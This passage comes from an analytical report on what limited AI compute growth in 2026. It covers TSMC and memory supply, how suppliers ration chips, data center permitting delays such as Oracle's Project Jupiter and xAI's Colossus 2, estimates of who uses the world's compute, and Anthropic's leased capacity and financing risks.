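In practice the limit could arrive sooner. Nvidia's Rubin chips use the 3 nm process, so spare capacity on older processes can't be used to make them. TSMC also reports growing orders for networking chips and for the general-purpose processors that run AI agents, both of which AI data centers need. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and many others, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones brought in 21%, so there is less phone production left to displace than the 12% figure suggests.

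TSMC already reports a shortage. In June 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). On a call in October, the company said that demand exceeded supply even after it had allowed for customers' finances and access to power. Press accounts of the call differ on the outlook for supply. The Korean report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) says TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027, while *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) says Wei declined to predict whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders.

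The shortage had not ended by late November, when DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) covered a government meeting in Taiwan meant to strengthen economic confidence. A TSMC executive's optimism at such an event is weak evidence of demand. The company's record capital spending is stronger evidence, because TSMC would lose a lot of money if the demand were not there.

### How suppliers ration chips

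Memory prices have risen a lot, but not enough to reduce demand to what factories can make, as they would in an ordinary market. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328% higher than a year earlier, with an operating margin of 80%. Most of that increase must reflect prices, since no memory maker can quadruple its output in a year. Buyers have kept ordering because components are a small part of what a finished system sells for. The four designers spent about $52 billion on components in 2025, while Nvidia alone had roughly $200 billion of data center revenue. The designers could pay much more for memory and still make a profit.

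Suppliers therefore ration by contract as well as by price. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). The agreements typically last five years, and some customers have asked for longer. Customers pay deposits, which discourage them from ordering more than they need, and the price moves within an agreed range. Hsiao (2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*) describes this as a departure from the industry's usual cycle of boom and bust. The arrangement favors buyers who can commit billions of dollars years ahead. A company that decides in 2027 that it needs more memory will find most of SK Hynix's capacity already reserved.

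Suppliers can also choose among customers. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC has become more open about the bargaining power its lead gives it. TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and their customers, and it has sent teams to check the construction and power supply of American data centers. It uses these checks to decide how much chipmaking capacity to build. If it also uses them to decide whom to supply first, a developer that secures power early will have a better chance of getting chips.

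Nvidia rations supply a second time when it decides who gets its finished chips. Its share of the world's HBM rose from roughly 45% in early 2024 to over 75% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, so most AI developers depend on its choices. In the quarter ending in January 2026, the five largest cloud companies and hyperscalers provided slightly over half of its data center revenue, but Nvidia said other customers led the growth.

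A company that designs its own chips avoids Nvidia's profit margin and doesn't have to wait for Nvidia to allocate it chips, but it still needs the same components as Nvidia. Google develops its TPU with Broadcom, and Amazon develops Trainium with partners such as Marvell and Alchip. The seventh-generation TPU uses TSMC's 3 nm process, and both companies' chips need HBM and CoWoS packaging. When TSMC's packaging capacity is sold out, any extra wafers for Google leave fewer for other customers.

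Custom chips have only partly freed Google from relying on Nvidia. By August 2024 it had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, worth about $15 billion, despite having made its own TPUs for years. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst's claim that a shortage of TPUs forced Google to buy Nvidia chips in large quantities. Google also had another reason to buy them, since many of its cloud customers prefer Nvidia. Custom chips can help smaller developers too. By April 2026, Broadcom was planning to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, which gives Anthropic another supplier to bargain with but doesn't increase the total number of chips.

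### Are chips or power the harder limit?

A developer that can't get grid power can build its own plant for around $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, but it can't quickly secure leading-edge chips by spending a similar amount. The most ambitious attempt to create a new supply is Terafab, a chipmaking project started by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. By October 2026 the project was discussing a partnership with TSMC, and TSMC's C.C. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared factory. Even the developer most willing to build its own infrastructure may therefore have to rely on TSMC.

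Building elsewhere also helps less with a chip shortage than with a power shortage. Power shortages mostly affect particular sites, so a developer waiting in a queue for power in Texas can look for a site in Ohio or abroad. Chips are easy to ship, so everyone who can legally buy them draws on the same world supply, and a shortage of memory limits the number of new AI chips everywhere.

The chip manufacturers say that power isn't what limits their customers. TSMC's inspectors reported that American cloud companies were well prepared. SK Hynix's chief financial officer forecast that cloud companies' capital spending would grow by more than 60% in 2027, and put growth in their secured power at over 100%. Both manufacturers want investors to believe that demand for their components will last, and "secured" power may include promises from utilities, which often deliver years late. Still, both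 have reason to check that their customers can power the chips, because otherwise they would be stuck with expensive factories.

Opinion about the main bottleneck has shifted repeatedly since 2023. At first buyers mostly complained about waiting for Nvidia's chips, and packaging was the tightest step in chip production into early 2025. By late 2025 the complaints were about power, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. Memory was nearly sold out at the same time, so the chip and power shortages have overlapped more than alternated. One company can have idle chips while another has a data center without chips, especially when both ordered years ahead and their sites opened at different times.

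Chips are probably the harder limit for the field as a whole in late 2026, but supply has so far grown very fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as many H100-equivalents in 2025 as in 2024, despite shortages of packaging and memory. The leading developers still don't have all the compute they want. In March 2026, some of Anthropic's heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Heim attributes part of that shortage to the difficulty of forecasting demand, since a developer that orders too much pays for chips it can't use. A developer that underestimated demand in 2024 would have run short even if the factories had had spare capacity.

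Power could become the tighter limit again in 2028. TSMC expects to be making 3 nm chips by the end of that year at two new fabs in Tainan, one in Arizona and one in Japan. A conventional gas plant ordered in 2026 would not be running until about 2030. If memory makers also expand faster than they now expect, developers could have more chips than they can power, and developers with their own generators would benefit most.

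## How much planned capacity is late, and are permits the cause?

In the spring of 2026, news sites reported that half of the American data center capacity planned for that year would open late or never. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the claim to an April 1 Bloomberg article that cited the research firm Sightline Climate. Sightline expected about 12 GW to come online in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction. If frontier developers had lost half of their new capacity, that would be strong evidence that physical limits slow the race.

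### Was half of 2026's capacity late?

A large data center usually takes more than a year to build, so one that hasn't broken ground by April won't open by December. The energy-intelligence firm Currence made much the same argument in July, from its own list of 777 announced sites larger than 50 MW. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Currence found 16 GW due in 2026, with about 5 GW under construction and 11 GW showing no visible progress. Currence expected 30–50% of the year's capacity to be late.

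That range doesn't fit Currence's own count. Currence gives a typical build time of 12–18 months, so sites with no visible construction in July had almost no chance of opening by December. Those sites account for 11 of the 16 GW, or 69%. Currence may have assumed that several gigawatts were further along than the visible construction suggested. If so, its figure for construction is too low, and SemiAnalysis makes the same criticism of Sightline.

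Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis in June, argue that Sightline's 12 GW includes projects that nobody should have expected in 2026. For example, Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open that year, but its website had little beyond a contact button and satellite images showed no work on the ground. Another developer, Cloudburst, planned a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, but promised only the first 50 MW for 2026. Some public estimates counted all 1.2 GW as due that year. Taking such announcements at face value overstates how much capacity is delayed.

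SemiAnalysis also argues that Sightline's 5 GW leaves out much real construction. By SemiAnalysis's reading of satellite images, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction at sites they were building for themselves. But Sightline's figure covered projects due in 2026, while a hyperscaler building in mid-2026 is also working on sites due in 2027 and 2028. The comparison is fair only if SemiAnalysis excluded those later sites.

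They also point out that their forecasts barely changed. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its estimate of the capacity that hyperscalers would have built for themselves by the end of 2026 by about 1%, and its estimate for leased sites by less than 5%. But a stable forecast can be wrong, and the total can stay stable when some sites are late if others open early. Knuhtsen and colleagues also say they correctly predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, but in June they could compare that prediction only with CoreWeave's own target.

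SemiAnalysis sells the forecasts it is defending, and the article includes a sales address and an attack on cheaper models that rivals built with AI coding tools. But the firm also reports bad news for the industry. It warned clients about late sites before CoreWeave's results in the third quarter of 2025, and it would lose credibility with investors if it missed such delays.

A proper test of either side would need a count of the capacity that opened during 2026, which none of these firms had when they wrote. OpenAI's Texas campuses provide a partial check. Oracle told investors in June that it had delivered 42% of the capacity at Abilene, and the last buildings there opened about four months after the mid-2026 target. The first part of the Shackelford County campus was close to opening thirteen months after Oracle signed the contract in August 2025. Oracle had reported in June that 115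 MW of power was available there more than a month early.

Currence's figures for 2025 suggest that delays on this scale are common. More than a quarter of the capacity expected that year missed its completion date, and developers quietly postponed another 10% of projects. So Sightline's count probably gives a fair idea of how unreliable announcements are, but it is probably a poor guide to how much computing capacity the leading developers lost. SemiAnalysis is probably closer there.

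### Build times at the largest sites

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date three milestones at the largest American AI campuses: the first visible land clearing or construction, the first sign of operation, and the point at which total power capacity reaches 1 GW. The dates are approximate, because sharp images are sporadic and companies disagree about whether a site becomes "operational" when it begins drawing power or when its first computers come online. Epoch AI's estimates of power capacity also depend on a model of cooling equipment that could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, although it was nearly exact in the two cases that Epoch AI could check.

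Epoch AI also finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every 10 months, or grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year. This is more relevant to racing than the national totals, because frontier developers use the largest sites. It doesn't show that those sites opened on time, because an equal delay at every leading site would leave the growth rate unchanged. If every record-setting campus had opened five months earlier, the record would still have doubled every 10 months, but it would have been about 40% higher on any given date. The steady doubling is evidence against delays at the largest sites getting rapidly longer.

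Whether a project counts as late also depends on what the builder promised. In March 2025, a company building a data center in New Jersey for the cloud firm Nebius said it would deliver the first 50 MW in four months. Delivery took ten or eleven months, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, because suppliers were late and the cooling took much longer to install than the shell took to build. Knuhtsen and colleagues still call that very fast by industry standards. A survey of schedules would therefore count the project as badly delayed, even though a survey of build times would count it as a success.

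### How permits cause delays

A data center that draws its power from the grid mainly needs local permission to use the land and put up the building. An elected council or county board often has to approve a zoning change, and opponents can speak at the hearing. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that developers increasingly withdraw a proposal before the vote if they expect to lose, because opponents elsewhere could cite a formal refusal. The developers then try a friendlier county, or redesign the project and apply again.

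Large companies can do this easily because they hold land in several places. If one site is refused, they still have others, whereas a smaller developer may have only one. Large companies also invest in good relations with local governments. Microsoft, for example, spent $31 million on a water reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, then leased it back to the city for $10 a year.

Generating power on site requires additional permits. A developer that builds a gas plant to avoid waiting for a grid connection needs an air permit, and it also needs approval for a pipeline if no suitable one reaches the site. These permits can cause delays of their own, and the rules for them differ by state.

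American air permits depend on a plant's potential to emit, meaning the amount of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full output all year. For gas plants, the pollutants that matter most are nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. Holbrook and colleagues set out the main federal thresholds, in US tons per year:

| Permit | When a gas plant needs it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Minor-source construction permit | Potential emissions below every major threshold | State or county review, with at least 30 days of public comment |
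| Major-source construction permit | 250 tons of any pollutant, or 100 tons for combined-cycle plants | Best available pollution controls, air-quality modeling and usually a year of monitoring data |
| Major-source permit where the air already fails a federal standard | 100 tons, falling to as little as 10 in the worst areas | The strictest controls, plus paying for emission cuts at other plants nearby |
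| Operating permit | 100 tons of any pollutant | Monitoring, reports and fees; the plant can apply after it opens |

The second and third rows cause most of the trouble. The law requires a decision on an ordinary major-source permit within a year of a complete application, but there are no national figures on how long decisions really take. How quickly a plant reaches the threshold follows from simple arithmetic:

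yearly emissions = emission rate × capacity × 8,760 hours

At 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, an illustrative rate for a plant with good controls, 250 MW of generators would emit about 241 tons a year. The plant would reach the 250-ton threshold for a major source at about 259 MW, and a 1 GW plant would emit nearly four times the threshold. In Dallas and Houston, where the air is worse, the threshold is 25 tons, which the same equipment would reach at about 26 MW.

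Developers can stay below the threshold for full review in several ways. They can install more generating capacity than the threshold allows and accept a legal cap on how much it runs, which makes the plant a "synthetic minor" source. If the owner later wants to change the cap, the plant faces the full review as if it were new. Developers can also use fuel cells, which emit very little. In Texas, the developer of a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant paid a $900 fee and received authorization in 26 days. Such a permit is cheap because it only confirms that the equipment fits a standard set of limits. It doesn't show that the project has a customer, a gas supply or funding.

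Even a plant with low emissions can end up in court. In Ohio, AEP's 73 MW of fuel cells at an Amazon data center stayed below the major-source thresholds, but the city of Hilliard appealed the air permit.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is the clearest case of permits delaying a frontier developer's site. Oracle is developing the campus for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, in southern New Mexico, with partners including the data center builder STACK. It would have about 1.3 GW of IT capacity. Oracle signed the contract in September 2025, and the public schedule had construction starting that winter and the first computers running by the end of 2026.

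The developers planned to power the campus with two gas plants, East and West, instead of the grid. Their affiliate Acoma applied for air permits on November 17, 2025, treating each plant as a separate minor source. Running all year at full output, East could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides and West up to 388 tons. Acoma offered to cap East at 248.90 tons and West at 249.97. The state environment department replied that it couldn't practically enforce limits so close to 250 tons. Acoma lowered both caps to 245 tons, and in January 2026 the department accepted the applications as complete and announced that it intended to issue the permits.

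Then more than 7,000 public comments arrived. Two state lawmakers asked for a public hearing, and in late March the department agreed to one and moved its decision from April 22 to July 21, according to States Newsroom. The developers then abandoned the turbines. Oracle (2026) announced on April 27 that up to 2.45 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells would power the whole campus instead. The new design would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, roughly 92% less than the capped turbines.

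The new design still needed an air permit, so the developers had to apply again. It also needed an equally reliable gas supply, and by then the pipeline was in trouble. The pipeline company Transwestern had agreed in September 2025 to have Green Chile, a new line only 17.8 miles long, in service by August 15, 2026. It applied in January to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate pipelines, using a fast track. This lets a company build without a full review of the individual project if it notifies FERC and no protest remains unresolved.

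Two agencies stopped it. On March 20, the State Land Office refused to let the line cross state trust land. In April, FERC staff protested because Transwestern had not supplied a finding from the state historic preservation office that the line wouldn't affect historic properties. Transwestern missed the May 13 deadline to produce it. The application then had to go through a full case-specific review, according to FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026). FERC planned to issue its environmental assessment on September 4 and gave other agencies until December 3 to decide.

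Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*, reports that by August the state had refused the route twice and the date for the pipeline had slipped to February 1, 2027. Holbrook and colleagues doubted even that date because they could find no comparable pipeline that FERC had approved so quickly.

The missing pipeline then delayed the new air permit. Opponents petitioned the New Mexico Supreme Court, arguing that a hearing on the power plant was premature while its gas supply lacked approval. The court halted the proceedings in late August and on September 1 refused the developers' request to partly resume them (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*). On September 17 it lifted the halt and rejected the challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The halt lasted less than a month,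 but the state still had to hold the hearing and decide on the permit by November 23. Oracle accused the project's opponents of "deliberately foot-dragging", States Newsroom reports.

In October, Oracle was considering trucking in gas, according to *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). Trucks might start up the first part of the campus, but they couldn't easily supply all of it. The pipeline would carry up to 400,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet of gas). If each truck carries 400 to 800 dekatherms, which is a rough assumption, matching the pipeline's full capacity would take 500 to 1,000 deliveries a day.

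Trucked gas would also be useless without the planned fuel-cell power plant. Construction of the plant had not started by mid-October because the developers were waiting for the air permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). In early November, the developers themselves joined the state in asking to postpone the hearing. By then, the site had finished buildings with no power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

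SemiAnalysis's forecast for the opening changed by more than a year and a half in three months. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power to 2029. In September, Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. FERC had acted unusually fast in the meantime, which probably explains part of the change. The size of the change also shows how uncertain forecasts for a single contested site are, even from a firm whose national totals hardly change.

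Oracle's schedule for New Mexico is ambiguous. On its June earnings call, Oracle said that delivery to the customer would begin in "1H27". Knuhtsen and colleagues take this to mean the first half of 2027, but Oracle's financial year begins in June, so it could also mean June to November 2026. Oracle gave the same date for Shackelford County, which was about to open in September 2026, and this fits the earlier period. If Oracle meant the earlier period, it has almost certainly missed its date in New Mexico. If it meant the first half of 2027, the first computers could still start on time, provided the gas arrives in the spring and the power plant is ready to use it. Oracle says in a footnote to a press release that its projections of the project's economic benefits assume approval of both the air permit and the pipeline.

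Being without Project Jupiter would be a real but limited setback for OpenAI. If OpenAI's data center capacity triples again in 2027, from 5–6 GW to 15–18 GW, the project would be roughly a tenth of the year-end total, and its absence would delay OpenAI by a little over a month of growth. If capacity only doubled, the delay would be two or three months. Both estimates assume that OpenAI doesn't rent other capacity in the meantime, though it would have strong reason to.

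### Colossus 2 and the state line

xAI avoided a similar delay by choosing which state would regulate its power plant. Its second large data center, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters north of the Mississippi border. In July 2025, an affiliate of xAI bought a former power plant site on the other side of the border, in Southaven. Because the turbines are in Mississippi, their air permit came under that state instead of Shelby County, Tennessee, which had handled the permit for Colossus 1.

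Mississippi let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines as temporary equipment for up to 12 months without an air permit, so xAI could generate power while it sought approval for a permanent plant. In March 2026, eight months after the land purchase, the state's permit board unanimously approved 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW. In New Mexico, by contrast, the developers had to wait for a permit before building the plant.

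This approach carries legal risk. Federal rules exempt some portable engines that stay on a site for less than a year, but the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January 2026 that larger turbines don't qualify. Mississippi relied on a state rule instead, and opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. If they win, other developers will find the method harder to copy, though xAI has already benefited from the early power.

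Pipeline permitting also varies by state. A company that builds a gas line entirely within Texas mainly has to satisfy one state agency, the Railroad Commission, and data center developers there increasingly build their own lines. Crusoe, for example, applied by itself for the line that feeds Abilene's power plant. In Louisiana, a 13-mile line for the utility plants that will power a Meta campus is scheduled to take 19 months from its federal filing to first service. But a developer building a private line in Texas can't force landowners to sell, so one refusal can mean a new route.

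Developers can therefore avoid many permitting delays by choosing the right state early. Project Jupiter's developers had much less freedom once they signed a contract and started building in Doña Ana County. Moving the campus would have meant abandoning the buildings, and Transwestern told FERC that it had found no workable alternative route for the pipeline.

### Moratoriums and local opposition

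By April 2026, lawmakers in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums, which freeze new data center permits while officials study the effects. Few of the proposals became law. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it. The ban would have had almost no effect on frontier developers, because companies planned less than 5 MW of data centers in the state. Four Indiana counties did enact moratoriums. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no data centers in any of the four, and the researchers' own forecasts included no projects there beyond the earliest stage.

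Their conclusion that moratoriums mostly happen in places that don't matter to the industry was reasonable in June, but Governor Abbott's August pause on new grid connections has weakened it, because Texas is set to host more on-site gas power for data centers than any other state. A statewide pause also held up the full gas permit for OpenAI's Shackelford County campus. Construction was already well under way and the power supplier had a smaller permit, so the pause threatened the later phases more than the opening.

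The Financial Times counted at least 47 large projects that were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026. The count reflects a lot of local conflict, but it is a poor measure of how much capacity frontier developers lost. A developer that withdraws a rezoning request in one county may get approval in the next, and many proposals never had a customer. Knuhtsen and colleagues checked cancellations and rejections across more than 20 states and found that nearly all of these projects had no equipment on order and no grid agreement. Their rule of thumb is that a project is fairly safe once it has at least two of land, a power source and permits, and preferably all three.

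Opposition of this kind could still make sites for later campuses harder to find and more expensive. Most winners of the November 2026 midterms take office in January 2027, when the sites due that year already have land and are under construction, so any new restrictions would mainly affect campuses planned for 2028 and beyond.

OpenAI has also lost planned capacity for reasons unrelated to permits. Bisnow's *Oracle Tamps Down AI Data Center Concerns With Big Earnings Beat* cites a Bloomberg report that Oracle and OpenAI dropped an 800 MW expansion at Abilene because of financing trouble and changes in OpenAI's demand forecast. Oracle denied parts of the report. According to Stocktwits' *Oracle Stock Draws Investor Attention*, Bloomberg had also reported that Oracle delayed some of OpenAI's other sites from 2027 to 2028. If the Abilene report is right, the dropped expansion is more than half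 the size of the capacity that permits are holding up in New Mexico.

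## Who gets computing capacity when it is scarce?

A developer that loses a planned site can rent capacity elsewhere, provided somebody else goes without. If the leading developers can always do this, shortages determine who has compute but don't slow the race among the leaders. How long they can continue depends on how much of the world's compute they already use, which is very different from how much they own.

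### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. In 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. A chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts toward Microsoft in estimates of ownership and toward OpenAI in estimates of use.

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The rise fits the view that shortages favor rich buyers, but it probably also reflects export controls, which limited what Chinese companies could buy. The other owners' combined holdings still more than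 doubled, even as their share fell from 37% to 29%, because the world's stock tripled in 2025 alone.

Use is much less concentrated. In September 2026, Epoch AI published these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
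| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but buyers need time to install them. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it took six months, about 12 million were running and the five used 51%. Epoch AI judged in May that the five probably used less than half, which fits a three-month installation time but not quite a six-month one. On the same assumptions, OpenAI used 11–15% of the world's compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 18–24%.

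Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives almost the same figure, 1.64 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the figure for Anthropic relies mainly on an estimate OpenAI gave investors in a memo. Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips between their AI labs and other work, such as choosing which videos and ads to show. Google also rents out about half of its AI compute through its cloud business. DeepMind therefore had roughly as much compute as OpenAI, although Google owned nearly three times as much as OpenAI used.

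### How long can the leaders outbid everyone else?

Epoch AI uses the word "headroom" for the compute that the leading developers don't yet use. While there is headroom, they can grow faster than the world's supply:

share after *t* years = starting share × (leaders' growth factor ÷ world's growth factor)^*t*

In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. The world's total triples every year, as it did in 2025. The two developers' share therefore grows by a third each year, reaching 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. It would reach 100% about seven months later.

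The same formula shows what happens if bottlenecks slow the growth of the world's compute. Suppose the total only doubles each year while the two developers keep quadrupling the amount they use, starting with 20 of 100 units. After one year, the total is 200 units and the developers use 80, so everyone else has gone from 80 units to 120. Up to this point, the developers have only had to buy a large part of the newly made chips. After the second year, the total is 400 and they use 320, which leaves 80 for everyone else. The others have now had to give up a third of the compute they were already running. About four months later, the two developers would be using all of the world's compute.

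The leaders can therefore keep growing through a supply slowdown by outbidding others, but the slowdown also means they will sooner have no more share to gain. That point comes even sooner if all five developers try to quadruple their capacity each year, starting from a combined 38% of the world's total. They would need all of the world's capacity by the spring of 2029 if the total keeps tripling each year, and by the spring of 2027 if it only doubles.

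Those dates are probably too early in one respect, because developers may not grow that fast. OpenAI forecast internally that it would have data center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from 3 in 2024 and 2025. The dates are too late in another respect, because some of the headroom isn't for sale. Other customers have reserved much of the world's cloud capacity under long contracts. Google and Meta also earn a great deal from the chips that run their advertising and would want a high price for them.

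Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of computing capacity, their capacity can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling it every year would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

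### The shortage of 2026

The leading developers ran short of compute in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes an informal estimate that demand for tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them was growing three- or fourfold.

Developers responded to the shortage by rationing. Anthropic tightened its usage limits and stopped some outside tools from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while its coding assistant, Codex, grew to four million users a week, according to Scientific American. Lennart Heim told the magazine that developers preferred limits to higher prices because limits let everybody use the product. This suggests that a developer's own customers lose compute first in a shortage, and that the researchers training its next model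 may be barely affected.

Cloud companies raised prices. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of renting AI chips rose about 30%, while SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise for the H100. The H100's rental price had fallen from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 in 2024, as expected for aging hardware. The reversal is good evidence that buyers couldn't get enough newer chips.

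Anthropic had already signed contracts for far more capacity, but most of it didn't exist yet. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 GW, with nearly 1 GW due by the end of 2026, and another 5 GW from Google and Broadcom that would start to arrive in 2027. Because a large data center can't be built in a month, Anthropic had to take over chips that somebody else had already installed to get compute that quickly.

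In May 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, the parent company of its rival xAI. The lease gave Anthropic more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month, and Anthropic immediately doubled the five-hour limits for subscribers to its coding product. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which also covers part of Colossus 2, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus reproduced in Willison (2026). A full year's rent is more than twice the $6.8 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. By October, further deals had brought the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

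*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) goes through the figures in Anthropic's revised prospectus. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took delivery of $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose to $9.9 billion, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

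Still, Anthropic's spending on compute more than tripled in six months of shortage, from reportedly about $3 billion in the first quarter. Even if it paid 40% more for every chip, it was using more than twice as much compute by the third quarter. This is the best evidence that a leading developer can keep growing quickly when capacity is scarce. It also shows that revenue matters as much as savings. Anthropic took in $17 billion that quarter, and a company with the same models but few customers could hardly have justified the price.

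The shortage may have eased since then. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers. Servers can go unsold even while memory factories are sold out, if the servers are in small lots or in places that large developers don't want. But the surplus could also mean that demand has slowed. If rental rates keep falling, smaller developers will benefit most, because they have the least capacity under long contracts.

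### Borrowed capacity

Anthropic secured most of its future compute without buying it. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). By November its purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). That is about thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue, though only $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026.

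In such deals, the developer promises to pay rent for years, and the data center's owner borrows against that promise to pay for chips and buildings. This lets the developer obtain far more compute than it could afford to buy, but it also makes the developer depend on its suppliers' ability to borrow. Some of those suppliers are neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips and often carry heavy debts.

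In October 2026 investors lost confidence in several neoclouds. Burns (2026), in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*, reports that one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds fell to about 79 cents on the dollar. At that price it yielded almost 16% a year, which is roughly what CoreWeave would have had to pay to issue more unsecured bonds. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, abandoned its stock market listing within three days of starting to market it. Shares in Elice, a South Korean neocloud, fell by 32% on their first day of trading. Microsoft canceled a British data center deal, which cast doubt on the listing plans of another neocloud, Nscale.

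A lack of customers doesn't seem to be the cause. Sirois (2026), in *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains*, notes that CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius both say they can't deliver as much compute as customers want. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies that rely on AI data centers for their revenue. That claim is too strong, and Musk has an interest in making these companies look weak because his company SpaceX competes with them to rent compute to the same customers. CoreWeave had raised $4.2 billion in September by selling notes that investors can exchange for shares, at 2.875% interest. Its best-rated secured loan, taken out in March at around 6%, still traded close to full value in late October. Lenders were still willing to lend against CoreWeave's collateral, but they wanted a much higher return on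 debt that depended on the company's own credit.

These problems can delay capacity for even a well-funded leading developer. Anthropic disclosed that about $213.8 billion of its commitments either could be terminated or depended on conditions such as a supplier's ability to find financing, facilities or permits. One of these commitments is a $45 billion contract with Nscale. Anthropic could cancel it if Nscale fails to finance its West Virginia data center or delivers it too late, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The effect on Anthropic's growth would come late, because the company expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the total by September 2027.

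A developer that rents computing capacity from rivals also risks losing it when they need it themselves. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Either side can end the SpaceX deals on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. If SpaceX then wanted the chips back to train its own models, Anthropic would have three months to replace them. Anthropic is trying to reduce this risk by leasing dedicated data centers through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which other companies find the land and power and manage the sites.

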